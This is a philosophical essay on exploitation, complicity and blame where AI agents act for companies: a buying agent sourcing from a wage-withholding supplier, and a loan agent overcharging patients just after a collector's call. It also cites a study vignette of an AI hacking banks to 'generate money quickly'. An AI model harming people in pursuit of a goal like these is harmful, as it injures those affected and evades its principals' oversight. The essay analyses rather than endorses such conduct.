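Philosophers distinguish structural injustice from one person's mistreatment of another. *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice* (Aragon and Jaggar, 2018) uses migrant domestic workers to explain the difference. An employer who assaults his housekeeper commits an interpersonal injustice, and a law that ties her visa to that employer is an institutional one. Structural injustice can arise without anyone setting out to harm her, because poor countries depend on money sent home, rich countries provide too little public care for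 the old, and people treat care as women's work. Together these conditions leave millions of women easy to dominate, including those who return home safely with all the pay they agreed to.

To be complicit in a wrong, someone must be linked to it in some way. On one view, the link is an intention to take part in a shared plan. Malmqvist instead looks for a causal contribution, which suits structural injustice better because hardly anyone who profits from it intends it to continue. A retailer that wants cheap goods, for example, shares no plan with a recruiter who sells jobs on credit. A causal test can also explain why the contractor is not complicit, since rebuilding one house at the normal price does nothing to encourage arson.

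A profitable deal can prolong the injustice behind it in several ways. Most directly, each order financially rewards the supplier for withholding pay. Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, add that companies can spend such profits on lobbying to preserve the conditions that produced them. Workers on very low pay cannot save enough to refuse the next bad offer. And, as Aragon and Jaggar argue, people who take part in an unjust practice usually reinforce it and help to make it seem normal.

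One objection is that a single buyer rarely makes a difference. If fifty retailers buy from the supplier, the workers' situation would probably be the same with forty-nine. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there are more than enough causes to produce the outcome and no single one seems necessary. Malmqvist answers that we should judge a buyer's contribution by the risk it carried beforehand.

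Suppose the supplier recruits indebted workers 500 at a time, once for every 10 million units ordered. A retailer's order of one million units will usually not lead to any new recruitment. But if the retailer can't tell how close the supplier is to recruiting the next batch, its order has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering one. The expected result is 50 more indebted workers, the same as if the supplier recruited one for every 20,000 units. Even if the order triggers no recruitment, the retailer has still imposed that risk on other people.

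This account works less well when another buyer is waiting. If a rival would immediately take any capacity the retailer gave up, the retailer's order might add almost no risk. Complicity would then shrink as the number of willing buyers grew, which seems backwards. A partial reply is that complicity, on this account, depends on what the retailer could reasonably expect when it placed the order, and a retailer seldom knows that a rival would replace it. But if every retailer runs a similar agent and all the agents watch the same suppliers, a replacement may be quite likely.

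### Where the theories disagree about the two agents

| Account | The retailer and the workers | The lender and the patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair terms (Wertheimer) | Not an exploiter, because the supplier sets the pay | Exploiter, because of the extra $180 |
| Disrespect (Sample) | Not an exploiter, because it does not deal with the workers | Exploiter, because it treats their distress as a chance to make money |
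| Domination (Vrousalis) | Not an exploiter, unless it controls how the supplier treats them | Exploiter only if they depend on this lender |
| Unfairness plus awareness (Ferguson) | Not an exploiter, because it does not deal with the workers | Exploiter if it knew or should have known that it was wronging them |
| Complicity (Malmqvist) | Complicit if its orders make more abuse likely | Complicit only if its loans help false billing to continue |

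In most rows, the retailer does not count as an exploiter because the theories start from a deal between exploiter and victim, and the retailer has no deal with the workers. Malmqvist and Szigeti advise against widening the term to cover everyone who knowingly profits, because that would obscure what is distinctive about wronging someone by exploiting her. A company can still be complicit in exploitation without being an exploiter, and what it then owes depends on how it was involved.

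The domination row is surprising in the lender's case. If a dozen other lenders would have given the patient the ordinary price that afternoon, this one had little power over her, and she overpaid because she was frightened and in a hurry. Under Wertheimer's theory, the extra $180 is still wrong, and it resembles Locke's example of selling an anchor to a captain in distress.

Suppose the system still contacted patients just after the collector's first call but charged them the normal price. The lender would look more like the contractor, and Wertheimer's objection would mostly disappear. An important difference would remain, because the homeowner needs a house, whereas the patient is borrowing to pay a bill she doesn't owe.

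The same fact bears on whether the lender is complicit. The lender did not contribute to the bills that the hospital had already sent. But every patient who borrows to pay a false bill adds to what the hospital collects, which gives it more reason to send more false bills. It is less clear whether this also reproduces a structural injustice. One dishonest hospital is an ordinary wrongdoer, although it relies on a wider system in which patients fear collectors and find it hard to challenge bills.

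### The defence that no one is worse off

The strongest defence of such deals is the non-worseness claim, which Zwolinski and others have developed. It holds that if one party has every right not to deal with the other, both agree and gain, and no outsider suffers, then dealing cannot be morally worse than not dealing. For example, nobody would blame a man for staying at home after a hurricane. If he drives to the disaster area and sells generators at high prices, his customers are better off than if he had stayed at home, so it seems odd to blame him for going.

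The defence is particularly strong against bans. Zwolinski opposes both new labour standards for sweatshops in poor countries and stricter enforcement of existing ones, because they raise the cost of employing people there. Companies may then move to places with looser rules or more productive workers, and many of the original workers would lose their best option. Wertheimer similarly argued that even ethicists' standards for medical research can drive sponsors away from the people those standards are meant to help.

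One reply is that the right to refuse a deal does not include the right to make it on any terms. The man in Malmqvist and Szigeti's example need not hire a housekeeper, but if he does, he may still owe her decent pay. Similarly, nobody has to have children, but parents must feed the ones they have. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. One can also accept it and draw the opposite lesson, that staying at home after the hurricane was worse than it looked.

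The claim also has conditions, and the buying agent's deal fails one of them. The retailer and the supplier both gain from the $8 price, but the workers, who are outsiders to the contract, lose $1.2 million. To use the defence, the retailer has to argue that the workers would be worse off without its order, which may be true. But if Malmqvist is right, the people who go into debt for the next batch of jobs are also outsiders, and the deal may leave them worse off than if the supplier had never expanded.

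The lender meets the conditions more easily, provided "better off" means better off than facing the collector with no money. If the patient could have had the bill cancelled by challenging it, even an interest-free loan to pay it leaves her worse off than a challenge would have. Whether she gains from the loan depends on how likely she was to challenge the bill.

Wenner and Gray object to judging a deal by whether the worker gains relative to no deal. That comparison treats her current situation as a given, when powerful companies may have helped to create it, a practice they call stage setting. In 2007, for example, American business groups in China warned that a proposed labour law would be "prohibitively expensive" and would damage foreign investment, and the final version gave workers less protection. A company that has lobbied to keep workers' alternatives poor can hardly take credit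 for offering something slightly better. Similarly, a thief who sells some of your own property back to you at the market price may leave you better off than if he had kept it, but he still owes you more than that.

The argument is strong against large multinationals and weaker against businesses that happen upon someone in trouble. Wenner and Gray give the example of a tow-truck driver, who probably did nothing to cause the breakdown. Nothing in the two invented cases suggests that the retailer or the lender lobbied anyone. But Wenner and Gray also count the pressure that companies put on governments by being ready to move their investment. A retailer whose agent switches to a cheaper supplier every week adds a little to that pressure, even if no one at the company has any contact with politicians.

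Wertheimer also disputed that a ban would hurt the victims. If a seller with a captive customer is forbidden to charge the high price, it may simply charge a lower one, because a reasonable profit is better than none. He accepted that this fails in a fiercely competitive market, where no seller can afford to offer better terms. But the lender already lends to similar borrowers for $180 less, presumably at a profit, so it would probably still lend to the patients if it had to charge them the same.

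The retailer's position is less certain. It could pay the $9.20 that full wages would require and still save money. But its agent may have found another supplier at $9, and then the workers would lose the order. A rule that made only this supplier pay properly could do the damage that Zwolinski predicts. A rule covering every supplier the agent can reach would do less damage, but some of those suppliers will be in countries that don't adopt it. The philosopher Jeremy Snyder would settle for employers paying as close to a living wage as they can while still having a reason to hire. Allen Wood points out an alternative to regulating the deal, which is to give people enough support that they can turn it down. Cancelling the false bills would protect the patients better than any limit on the price of loans.

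### Can a system without intentions exploit anyone?

On most accounts, an exploiter has to benefit, or at least try to. The loan agent does neither in any ordinary sense, since the $900,000 goes to the lender. Nor do the agents in the vending tests, whose profits would have belonged to the business's owner. This is a reason to doubt that current AI systems are exploiters, even if they have something like intentions.

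We can use Wertheimer's idea of mediated exploitation to identify whom to accuse of exploitation instead. Malmqvist and Szigeti explain that one person sometimes asks another to seek a benefit for him from a third. The intermediary may be following orders, acting under threat or innocently unaware that the deal is exploitative. He is then a proxy, and the real exploiter is the person he acts for. The loan agent closely fits this description. The lender told it to seek income from borrowers, and it did so by overcharging patients in distress, so the lender exploits them.

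The proxy argument doesn't apply to the retailer in the same way. The buying agent acts as the retailer's proxy when it deals with the supplier, but the supplier isn't acting as anyone's proxy. It withholds its workers' pay for its own benefit, and was doing so before the agent found it. If the retailer is to blame for what happens to the workers, the reason has to be complicity or something similar.

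Using an AI system also differs from using a human proxy because there may be nobody who knowingly does wrong. A man who sends an unwitting employee to exploit someone usually knows what he is doing. In the loan agent's case, the system doesn't understand the wrong and the managers never looked for it. Wertheimer's argument attributes the deal to the lender rather than the system, but it doesn't show that the lender knew about the wrong.

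How much the lender's awareness matters depends on the theory of exploitation. If exploitation means unfair terms, the lender exploited 5,000 people whether or not anyone noticed, because a price can be unfair without anyone intending it. Ferguson's account requires more, but a lender can meet it by failing to notice what it should have noticed. This lender could have foreseen the overcharging much more easily than the false bills, so it can be guilty of exploiting frightened people by overcharging them but not of knowingly profiting from fraud.

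## Many hands: who can be blamed when no one chose the outcome

In the loan case, a manager at the lender might have set the income goal, an analyst might have chosen the records that the system learned from, and a compliance officer might have approved the project because every loan was legal. Engineers at the software company built a system that any lender could use. All of them could truthfully say that they never decided to overcharge frightened patients. It is easier to conclude that the lender exploited 5,000 people than to find anyone there who deserves the blame.

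### From government offices to AI supply chains

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result (quoted in Braham and van Hees, *Voids or Fragmentation*). The difficulty is one of principle because, even with perfect records of who did what, each person's contribution may look too small or too innocent to justify much blame.

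In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) reports her point that groups and organisations usually produce software, often with components that somebody else wrote. She also noticed that vendors claimed strong ownership of their software while denying accountability for what it did.

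Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services have changed the problem. Vendors used to combine components into one finished product. Today a company often builds its product on services that other companies run, and each of those companies keeps control of its own part. In the buying case, the retailer sets the goal, the model company runs the model, and a third company might supply the list of factories. Nobody controls the whole arrangement, and the companies involved can change from one task to the next.

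Each company also knows little about the others. It generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom they deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon". The model company doesn't know every use its customers will find for the model, and the retailer doesn't know how the model company trained or tested it. Often no company knows enough about both the model and its uses to assess the risks properly.

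This problem arises twice with the buying agent, because both the agent and the goods it buys have supply chains. The retailer knows the supplier but not the recruiter, and the model company may know neither. Of these, only the retailer is part of both chains, and even it knows only who is a step or two away in each.

A company may see little of what happens along the chain and still have a lot of control over it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some companies in a chain provide only supporting services, which a customer could replace without affecting the outcome, while a large AI provider can change or withdraw its service at any time. A model company that can alter the behaviour of every retailer's agent overnight can't say that the product is out of its control.

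### The responsibility gap and its critics

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the more radical argument that blaming a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does stops being fair once machines learn from experience. We normally blame them because they can control the machine and predict what it will do, but he thought nobody could do either well enough with a learning machine. He called the result a responsibility gap. The gap doesn't depend on how many people are involved, since even someone who built and ran a learning machine alone might be blameless for what it did.

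The AI system can't be blamed either, if most philosophers are right that AI systems can't be morally responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that they can't be because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

Critics reply that people can foresee a kind of harm, as the lender could, without predicting the details. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite. People can then be blamed for taking the risk, even if nobody chose the result.

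Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias combined several problems. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, including one in blame and another in public accountability. Trystan Goetze argues that designers should sometimes take responsibility for what their systems do even when they are not at fault, because those systems are so closely tied to their work.

The critics seem to be right about most of what happened in the two invented cases. The supplier and the hospital knew what they were doing, so they can be blamed for the original wrongs, and someone can be blamed for the overcharging too. Matthias's argument is strongest for the lender's part in collecting on the false bills, but a human loan officer might also have missed that they were false.

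A company may also have reasons to encourage the impression that nobody is to blame. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for the use of technology to obscure one's own part in an outcome. A company does this when it lets a process make a decision that the company is answerable for, presents that process as neutral or reliable, and so draws attention away from its own actions.

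Suppose a patient complains about the extra $180 and the lender replies that an objective algorithm set her price. The reply may be accurate, but it leaves out that the lender chose income as the algorithm's goal, let it vary the price and kept the money. In agency laundering, unlike in a responsibility gap, someone is to blame. The patient may not see the difference, since in both cases everyone she speaks to refers her to the system. She would need to know who set the goal, who approved it and what they checked.

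### Measuring one party's blame

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to make judgements about blame more exact. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their measure on how much someone could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome, and at what cost:

blame = (risk as things were − risk with the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

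If the alternative would not have reduced the risk, the score is zero. If it would have cost no more than what the person actually did, there is no discount. When there are several alternatives, the highest score is used. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the smaller the discount.

The discount exists for cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His choice determined whether Tom died, yet few people would blame him.

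Now suppose there was a 60% chance that the buying agent would place the order with a supplier that withholds pay. The retailer could have checked labour conditions first, and the model company could have built in a default warning about suspiciously low prices. With *N* set at $500,000, the scores are:

| Alternative | Risk falls from 0.6 to | Extra cost | Calculation | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
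| Retailer checks labour conditions | 0.1 | $50,000 | 0.5 × 450,000 / 500,000 | 0.45 |
| Model company adds a warning | 0.4 | $100,000 | 0.2 × 400,000 / 500,000 | 0.16 |

The scores add up to 0.61, but the total isn't fixed. If each company could have removed the whole risk for nothing, each would score 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The model company therefore can't excuse its failure by pointing to the retailer's larger one. Compensation payments, by contrast, have to add up to the loss.

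Each score takes the other company's conduct as given. If the model company had added the warning, the risk would have been 0.4, and a check that reduced it to 0.1 would give the retailer a score of 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The retailer scores 0.45 partly because the model company did nothing, which meant the check would have reduced the risk by more.

The retailer can't reduce its score to zero by saying it never thought about wages. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use the probabilities a person should have had in mind. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with a heart condition. The doctor honestly believes the drug is safe, but the calculation shouldn't use that belief. Similarly, the retailer could have worked out from the price that something might be wrong.

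The score also applies to one outcome at a time. The lender could almost certainly have prevented the extra $180 by capping its prices, so its score for the overcharging is close to 1 before any discount for cost. But no change to the loans could have stopped the bills the hospital had already sent, so the lender's score for those bills is zero.

For the same reason, the model company's score of 0.16 covers only one retailer's order. If 200 retailers used the agent and faced the same risk, a single $100,000 warning would prevent 40 abusive orders on average, at $2,500 each. The retailer's check costs $50,000 and prevents half an order on average, which is $100,000 per order prevented. A company can therefore have a low score for each harm even if it missed the cheapest way to prevent many of them.

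The scores depend heavily on *N*, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is somewhat subjective. The two scores rise to about 0.50 and 0.20 when *N* is $5 million, and fall to 0.27 and 0.02 when it is $110,000. The retailer scores higher every time, so the ranking here is more reliable than the exact numbers.

A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a cost. The supplier could have reduced the risk to its workers from 1 to 0 by paying them $1.2 million, so *N* has to be larger than that. If *N* is $2 million, the supplier scores 0.40 and the retailer 0.49, which wrongly makes the company that withheld the pay seem less blameworthy than the one that failed to check. The mistake is to count money the supplier already owed its workers as a cost of treating them properly. If that money is left out, the supplier scores 1.

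The $50,000 figure for the retailer involves the same choice. The check would move the order away from an abusive supplier half the time. If we counted the $1.2 million tainted saving lost each time, the expected cost would rise by $600,000, twelve times the price of the check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever uses the measure choose which costs to include. So we have to decide which gains a company was entitled to keep before we can calculate how much to blame it.

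*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) raises a different problem with costs. A man has to choose between putting 1,000 yuan towards a stranger's medical bill and spending it on a wheelchair for his own sick child, and he buys the wheelchair. He gets no discount because helping the stranger would have cost no more than the wheelchair, even though it would have meant a real sacrifice. Similarly, a retailer that spent $50,000 on an environmental audit instead of a labour check would score 0.50, while one that spent nothing would score 0.45. The paper suggests that counting the whole cost of helping may be better in such cases.

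### When another buyer would have taken the order

Like Malmqvist's account of complicity, the measure has trouble with the defence that someone else would have bought the goods anyway. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen sharing a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference and his blame score is close to zero, even though the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

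Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would take any factory capacity the retailer gave up. The labour check would still move the retailer's order away from an abusive supplier half the time, but in nine out of ten of those cases the workers would be underpaid for the rival's order instead. The risk to them falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, and the retailer's score drops from 0.45 to 0.045.

That calculation treats the harm as these workers going unpaid, no matter who buys the goods. If the harm is that the retailer's own order went to an abusive supplier, the rival doesn't matter and the score stays at 0.45. The strength of the defence therefore depends on whether the retailer has to answer for the workers' situation or for its own part in it.

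*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) holds people responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. An act is a causal factor if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Two snipers who hit a victim in the heart at the same moment both count as causes, even though either shot alone would have been fatal. The retailer also counts as a cause, unlike a rival that never placed an order, because its order and the supplier's practice of withholding pay were together enough for people to do that work without full pay. The retailer also could have bought elsewhere.

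In later work, Braham and van Hees explain that doing otherwise means choosing something less likely to make you a cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. He turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of how the switches are wired, turning his on has only a 40% chance of counting as a cause of the explosion, while leaving it off would have had a 60% chance. He has minimised his chance of being a cause while making the explosion more likely.

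Beckers therefore holds people who caused an outcome responsible if they believed that an alternative would have made it less likely. They are also responsible if they believed that an alternative would have left the chance of the outcome unchanged but made them less likely to be a cause of it. This second condition covers a firing squad of ten in which every member is sure that the others will shoot. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, none of them would be to blame, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

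Beckers also tightens the definition of a cause. If we simply extend Braham and van Hees's test to chains of events, a retailer that refuses to buy from the supplier could count as a cause of the abuse because its refusal let the rival in. Beckers avoids this by asking whether the opposite choice would have produced the same outcome in the same way.

To measure degrees of responsibility, Beckers adds the reduction in the chance of the outcome to a weighted reduction in the chance of causing it. The weight is left open. If it is 0.5, the retailer's results are:

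| Chance that a rival steps in | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers | Braham and van Hees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 | 0.75 | Responsible |
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.30 | Responsible |
| Certain | 0 | 0.25 | Responsible |

The two sets of scores are on different scales because Beckers leaves out the cost of the alternative and measures responsibility, which is necessary for blame but not the same thing. The useful comparison is therefore how the scores change. A waiting rival lowers the retailer's score on Beckers' measure, but not to zero. That seems the most sensible result, because the retailer had less power to help the workers but still chose to be the company that profited from them.

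A retailer could also argue that the rival would treat the workers even worse. If so, leaving would make the harm more likely, and under Beckers' definition the retailer wouldn't be responsible for failing to leave. But leaving is rarely the only alternative. The retailer could also have offered $9.20 a unit on condition that the supplier proved it was paying its workers in full.

### Blaming a group and dividing the blame

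Friedenberg and Halpern first ask how hard it would have been for the fishermen to work together. Even as a group, the fishermen deserve little blame if they share no language, but they deserve a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. Fifty competing retailers would normally find it hard to agree on which suppliers to avoid. But if they all use an agent from the same model company, a change to the agent's default settings could coordinate them with very little effort.

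Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the group's blame, taken over every order in which the members could join. They show that this is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the members makes no difference, and anyone who contributes more to every possible group gets a larger share.

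If the retailer and the model company could coordinate for free, their group score would be 0.45, which comes from doing only the labour check. Doing the check and adding the warning would cost $150,000 and score at most 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, even if together they removed all the risk. The retailer adds 0.45 if it joins first and 0.29 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.37. The model company adds 0.16 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 0.08.

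These shares add up to the group's score, so a larger share for one company means a smaller share for the other. The model company's share is 0.08, lower than its individual score of 0.16, because the two companies' options overlap. The company might prefer to quote the lower number, but the overlap is no reason to think that leaving out the warning was any less of a failure.

The method can also assign blame to people who did the right thing. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a seven-member committee rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. One member who voted for it still gets a blame score of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. By the same reasoning, a retailer that buys only from honest suppliers might deserve a little blame for what its competitors do.

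Some philosophers doubt that we can always divide a group's blame among its members. David Cooper compared a group's blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a fixed amount in each. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. On their account, neither friend is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

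Braham and van Hees use "responsibility void" for an outcome that no one is responsible for, and "fragmented responsibility" for cases where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a decision procedure that lets no single person dictate the result can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation.

In the loan case, the manager may be responsible for making income the only goal, the analyst for including the date of a collector's first call, and the software company for selling a system with no limit on prices. None of them is responsible for everything that happened to the patients. But an inquiry that looks only for one person responsible for everything may find nobody and wrongly conclude that no one was responsible for anything.

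### Whom people blame in practice

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how ordinary people make these judgements. In five experiments, nearly 700 people in the UK and the US read about an AI system that stole money by hacking into bank accounts. They rated how far each party caused the loss and how much it was to blame, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each party.

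In the basic version, a user asks the system to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to hack the bank. This is the version most like the buying agent. In others, the user orders the hacking, or the system chooses both the goal and the method. Later experiments added a developer or described the AI system as two separate parts. The average ratings, with causality first and blame second, were:

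| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | not mentioned |
| User only asks for money | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | not mentioned |
| AI system chooses the goal too | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its own test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| User only asks for money, developer did too little testing | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
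| User only asks for money, AI system has two parts | 25 / 28 | language model 69 / 70, tool that acts 78 / 79 | not mentioned |

Blame shifted most when the user let the system choose the method. The user's blame fell from 87 to 50, and the system's rose from 47 to 74. Letting the system choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. So people seem to judge a manager who sets only a goal much more leniently than one who orders the harmful act, and about as leniently as someone whose AI system chose its own goal.

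Participants blamed humans more than AI systems in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the story so that an AI system asked for money and a person decided to hack the bank, participants rated the person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI system that made the same decision in the original story. They rated the blame of the AI system that asked for money at 26, compared with 50 for the human user who had made the request.

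Participants blamed the developer heavily even though it was further from the theft. In the version where the developer had done too little testing, its average blame was higher than the AI system's. Carro and Lagnado found that adding the developer to the story reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the new story said the user had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The drop only just reached statistical significance, and a direct test did not find it significantly larger than the change in the AI system's ratings.

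Dividing the AI system into parts had a stronger effect. Describing it as a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had made the same request. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed everyone fully, but they seem to have divided a fixed amount of blame among them. A model company encourages the same mistake when it points to a retailer's larger failure.

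Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI system played the main role. But Matthias's claim was about whether it is fair to blame anyone, and a survey can't settle that. People also placed much of the blame on the system, which can't answer for the harm or compensate anyone.

In these stories, unlike the buying and loan cases, the user is a private individual and there is no earlier wrong to exploit. People might judge a company that kept the profits more harshly. Still, the last experiment suggests that agency laundering could work without any false statements. A lender that described its pricing model, timing model and messaging tool as separate systems might be blamed less than one that said it had used AI to set its prices.

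## Duties of those who set the goal, supply the tool or take the profit

A score for how far the retailer could have reduced the risk leaves out the retailer's relationship to the wrongdoers. A retailer that had never heard of the workers' debts could score the same as one that helped the supplier recruit the workers. Most people would think the second retailer owes the workers much more.

### Three sons

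Malmqvist and Szigeti examine that difference by giving the man with the underpaid housekeeper an adult son, in three versions.

In Fortunate Son, the father gives his son the money he has saved on housework. The son never asked for it and doesn't know where it came from. In Exacting Son, the son keeps asking for money and the father answers that his household costs too much to run. "Lower your costs then! I don't care how," the son replies. The father hires the woman and passes on the saving, and the son takes it knowing how his father made it. In Son at Home, the son lives with his father. He heard about the woman from a friend and suggested hiring her, he interprets between her and his father, and he eats the meals she cooks. He wants the arrangement to last and tells them both so, but only his father decides her pay and conditions.

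Malmqvist and Szigeti call only the son at home an exploiter. The usual theories of exploitation can't explain why, because in every version the father sets the wage, takes advantage of the woman's need and can dismiss her. Malmqvist and Szigeti therefore use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, which distinguishes two friends on a walk from two strangers on the same path. Bratman sets three conditions. Each person must intend the joint activity, including the other's part in it, and they must fit their plans together. Each must keep track of what the other is doing and adjust to it. All of this must be openly known to both.

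The son at home meets all three. If the woman wanted to leave for a better-paid job, he would try to talk her out of it. He and his father are doing something together that amounts to exploitation, so both are exploiters even though their parts differ, just as two people can paint a house together when one of them only buys the paint and scrapes the walls. They don't have to think of it as exploitation, as long as they intend to get her work on those terms.

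The exacting son fails at least the first two conditions. He would have been just as happy if his father had spent less on food or given up a weekend trip, so he never intended for his father to hire anyone. Malmqvist and Szigeti still blame him, because he knew or should have known that his demands might lead to someone being underpaid. They follow Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin in treating a person as complicit if he knowingly contributes to another's wrong. A gun shop employee who sells to a customer he expects to commit murder is complicit in this sense, even if he doesn't want anyone to be killed.

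Christopher Kutz sets a lower standard. On his account, people act together if they intentionally contribute to a collective end that they understand in overlapping ways, even if they barely respond to each other and don't want the group to succeed. The exacting son might then be acting jointly with his father, since both are trying to free up money for the son. Lepora and Goodin, among other critics, object that this account makes it hard to tell a partner in crime from someone who merely contributes. The difficulty is obvious in commerce, where a buyer and a seller nearly always share the end of getting the goods delivered. But Kutz separates participants who want the joint activity to succeed from those who don't, so even on his account the two sons are in different positions.

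### Where the companies fit

A retailer whose only instruction to an agent is to cut costs is more like a fortunate son who happened to have asked for money than like the exacting son, unless it should have known about the debts. It resembles the exacting son in having made a demand, with the supplier as the father. But the son made his demand to the exploiter himself, whereas the retailer made its demand to an agent, which looked for a supplier that was already cheap. The son also knew about the housekeeper when he took the money, while nobody at the retailer knew about the debts.

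It may well have had reason to ask questions, since the price was $1.20 below what even a very efficient factory would need to charge. "I don't care how" is no defence here, and in the son's case it is part of what makes him blameworthy. Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, go further, arguing that people can lose their innocence by intending, in certain ways, to benefit from a wrong, even if they did nothing to bring it about and could not have avoided the gain. An example might be a purchasing manager who suspects that a price depends on withheld pay and builds next year's budget around that price.

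A developer that supplies a general-purpose model is less involved than the gun shop employee, because it doesn't know what a particular customer will do. Its role becomes more like that of the son at home if it works with customers on the harmful part. Suppose the lender's software company notices that its system earns most just after a debt collector's first call, so it builds a feature that times offers to that moment, adjusts it every month with the lender's staff, and takes a share of the extra income. Each company then intends the other's contribution and responds to what the other does, and both know this. The software company never sets a price, just as the son never sets the wage, but by Bratman's conditions it exploits the patients together with the lender. If it had only sold the system, knowing how lenders use it, it would be complicit but not an exploiter.

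The lender exploits the patients by overcharging them, so it is in the father's position for that wrong. It starts out as a fortunate son with respect to the hospital's false bills. It could become a son at home if it paid for early notice of which bills were going to collectors and the hospital then timed its referrals to suit the lender.

Shareholders and customers are usually like the fortunate son. Someone who owns 0.01% of the retailer has an interest in about $120 of the withheld wages and will probably never find out about them. An investor who threatens to remove the directors unless they cut costs by whatever means is closer to the exacting son.

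### When an optimizer stands in between

Bratman's conditions concern what people intend, so a company might avoid meeting them by using an AI agent. A human buyer at the retailer who shared sales forecasts with the supplier, suggested savings and moved deliveries to suit its shifts would have gone a long way towards acting jointly with it. An AI agent could do the same things. If it has no intentions of the relevant kind, and the managers have never thought about the supplier, there is no shared intention. The retailer would then get the practical benefits of cooperation but could be criticised, at most, as a contributor.

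We could reply that the agent's conduct counts as the retailer's, just as the loan agent's overcharging counts as the lender's. The retailer certainly did place the order, but attributing it to the company doesn't mean that anyone there planned it. A better reply is that someone can bear serious responsibility without acting jointly. Malmqvist and Szigeti say that because the exacting son gained the money, he may have to make larger sacrifices for the woman than the son at home, even though he is not an exploiter. Managers can also come to intend the arrangement later, by reviewing the agent's choice, learning how the supplier operates and keeping the arrangement going, whoever first thought of it.

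A company may also learn of the wrong only after it has begun to profit. Suppose the retailer orders its million units in four equal lots, and after the second a charity sends it a credible report about the withheld pay. Each pair of orders saves the retailer $600,000 in unpaid wages. Suppose too that it had no reason to suspect anything when it placed the first two, but it places the last two knowing about the withheld pay. From the third order on, it is at best in the position of the exacting son, and we don't need a theory of innocent benefit to explain why it owes the workers something.

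The retailer's responsibility is less clear if only the agent reads the report. An agent that follows news about suppliers might find the report within hours and give it no weight, because its goal is price. No human at the retailer would then know about it. But the exacting son is to blame for what he could and should have known, and the retailer could likewise have told its agent to pass such reports on to a person. A retailer that failed to do so is in much the same position as a company that doesn't open its post.

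### Grounds for a duty to repair

A remedial duty is a duty to help put a bad situation right, and it falls more heavily on some people than on others. The term comes from David Miller. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Miller argued that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we have to hold somebody responsible for relieving it. In 2001 he proposed four grounds for choosing whom: moral responsibility for the situation, a causal connection to it, ties of community with the victims, and the capacity to help.

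In the workers' case, these grounds apply to different people. The supplier and the recruiter are morally responsible, as is the retailer from the third order onward. Those causally connected to the harm also include the model company whose agent chose the supplier, though Malmqvist and Szigeti think it rather arbitrary to burden people merely for being part of the causal chain that led to a harm. The ground of community applies to the workers' own country and perhaps to their union.

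*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) discusses Miller's complaint that the idea of capacity mixes up how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would be for them. The person who can help most effectively may not be the one who can help most easily. The supplier could end the abuse tomorrow but might have to find $1.2 million to do it, while a rich shareholder could find the money easily but has no control over the factory.

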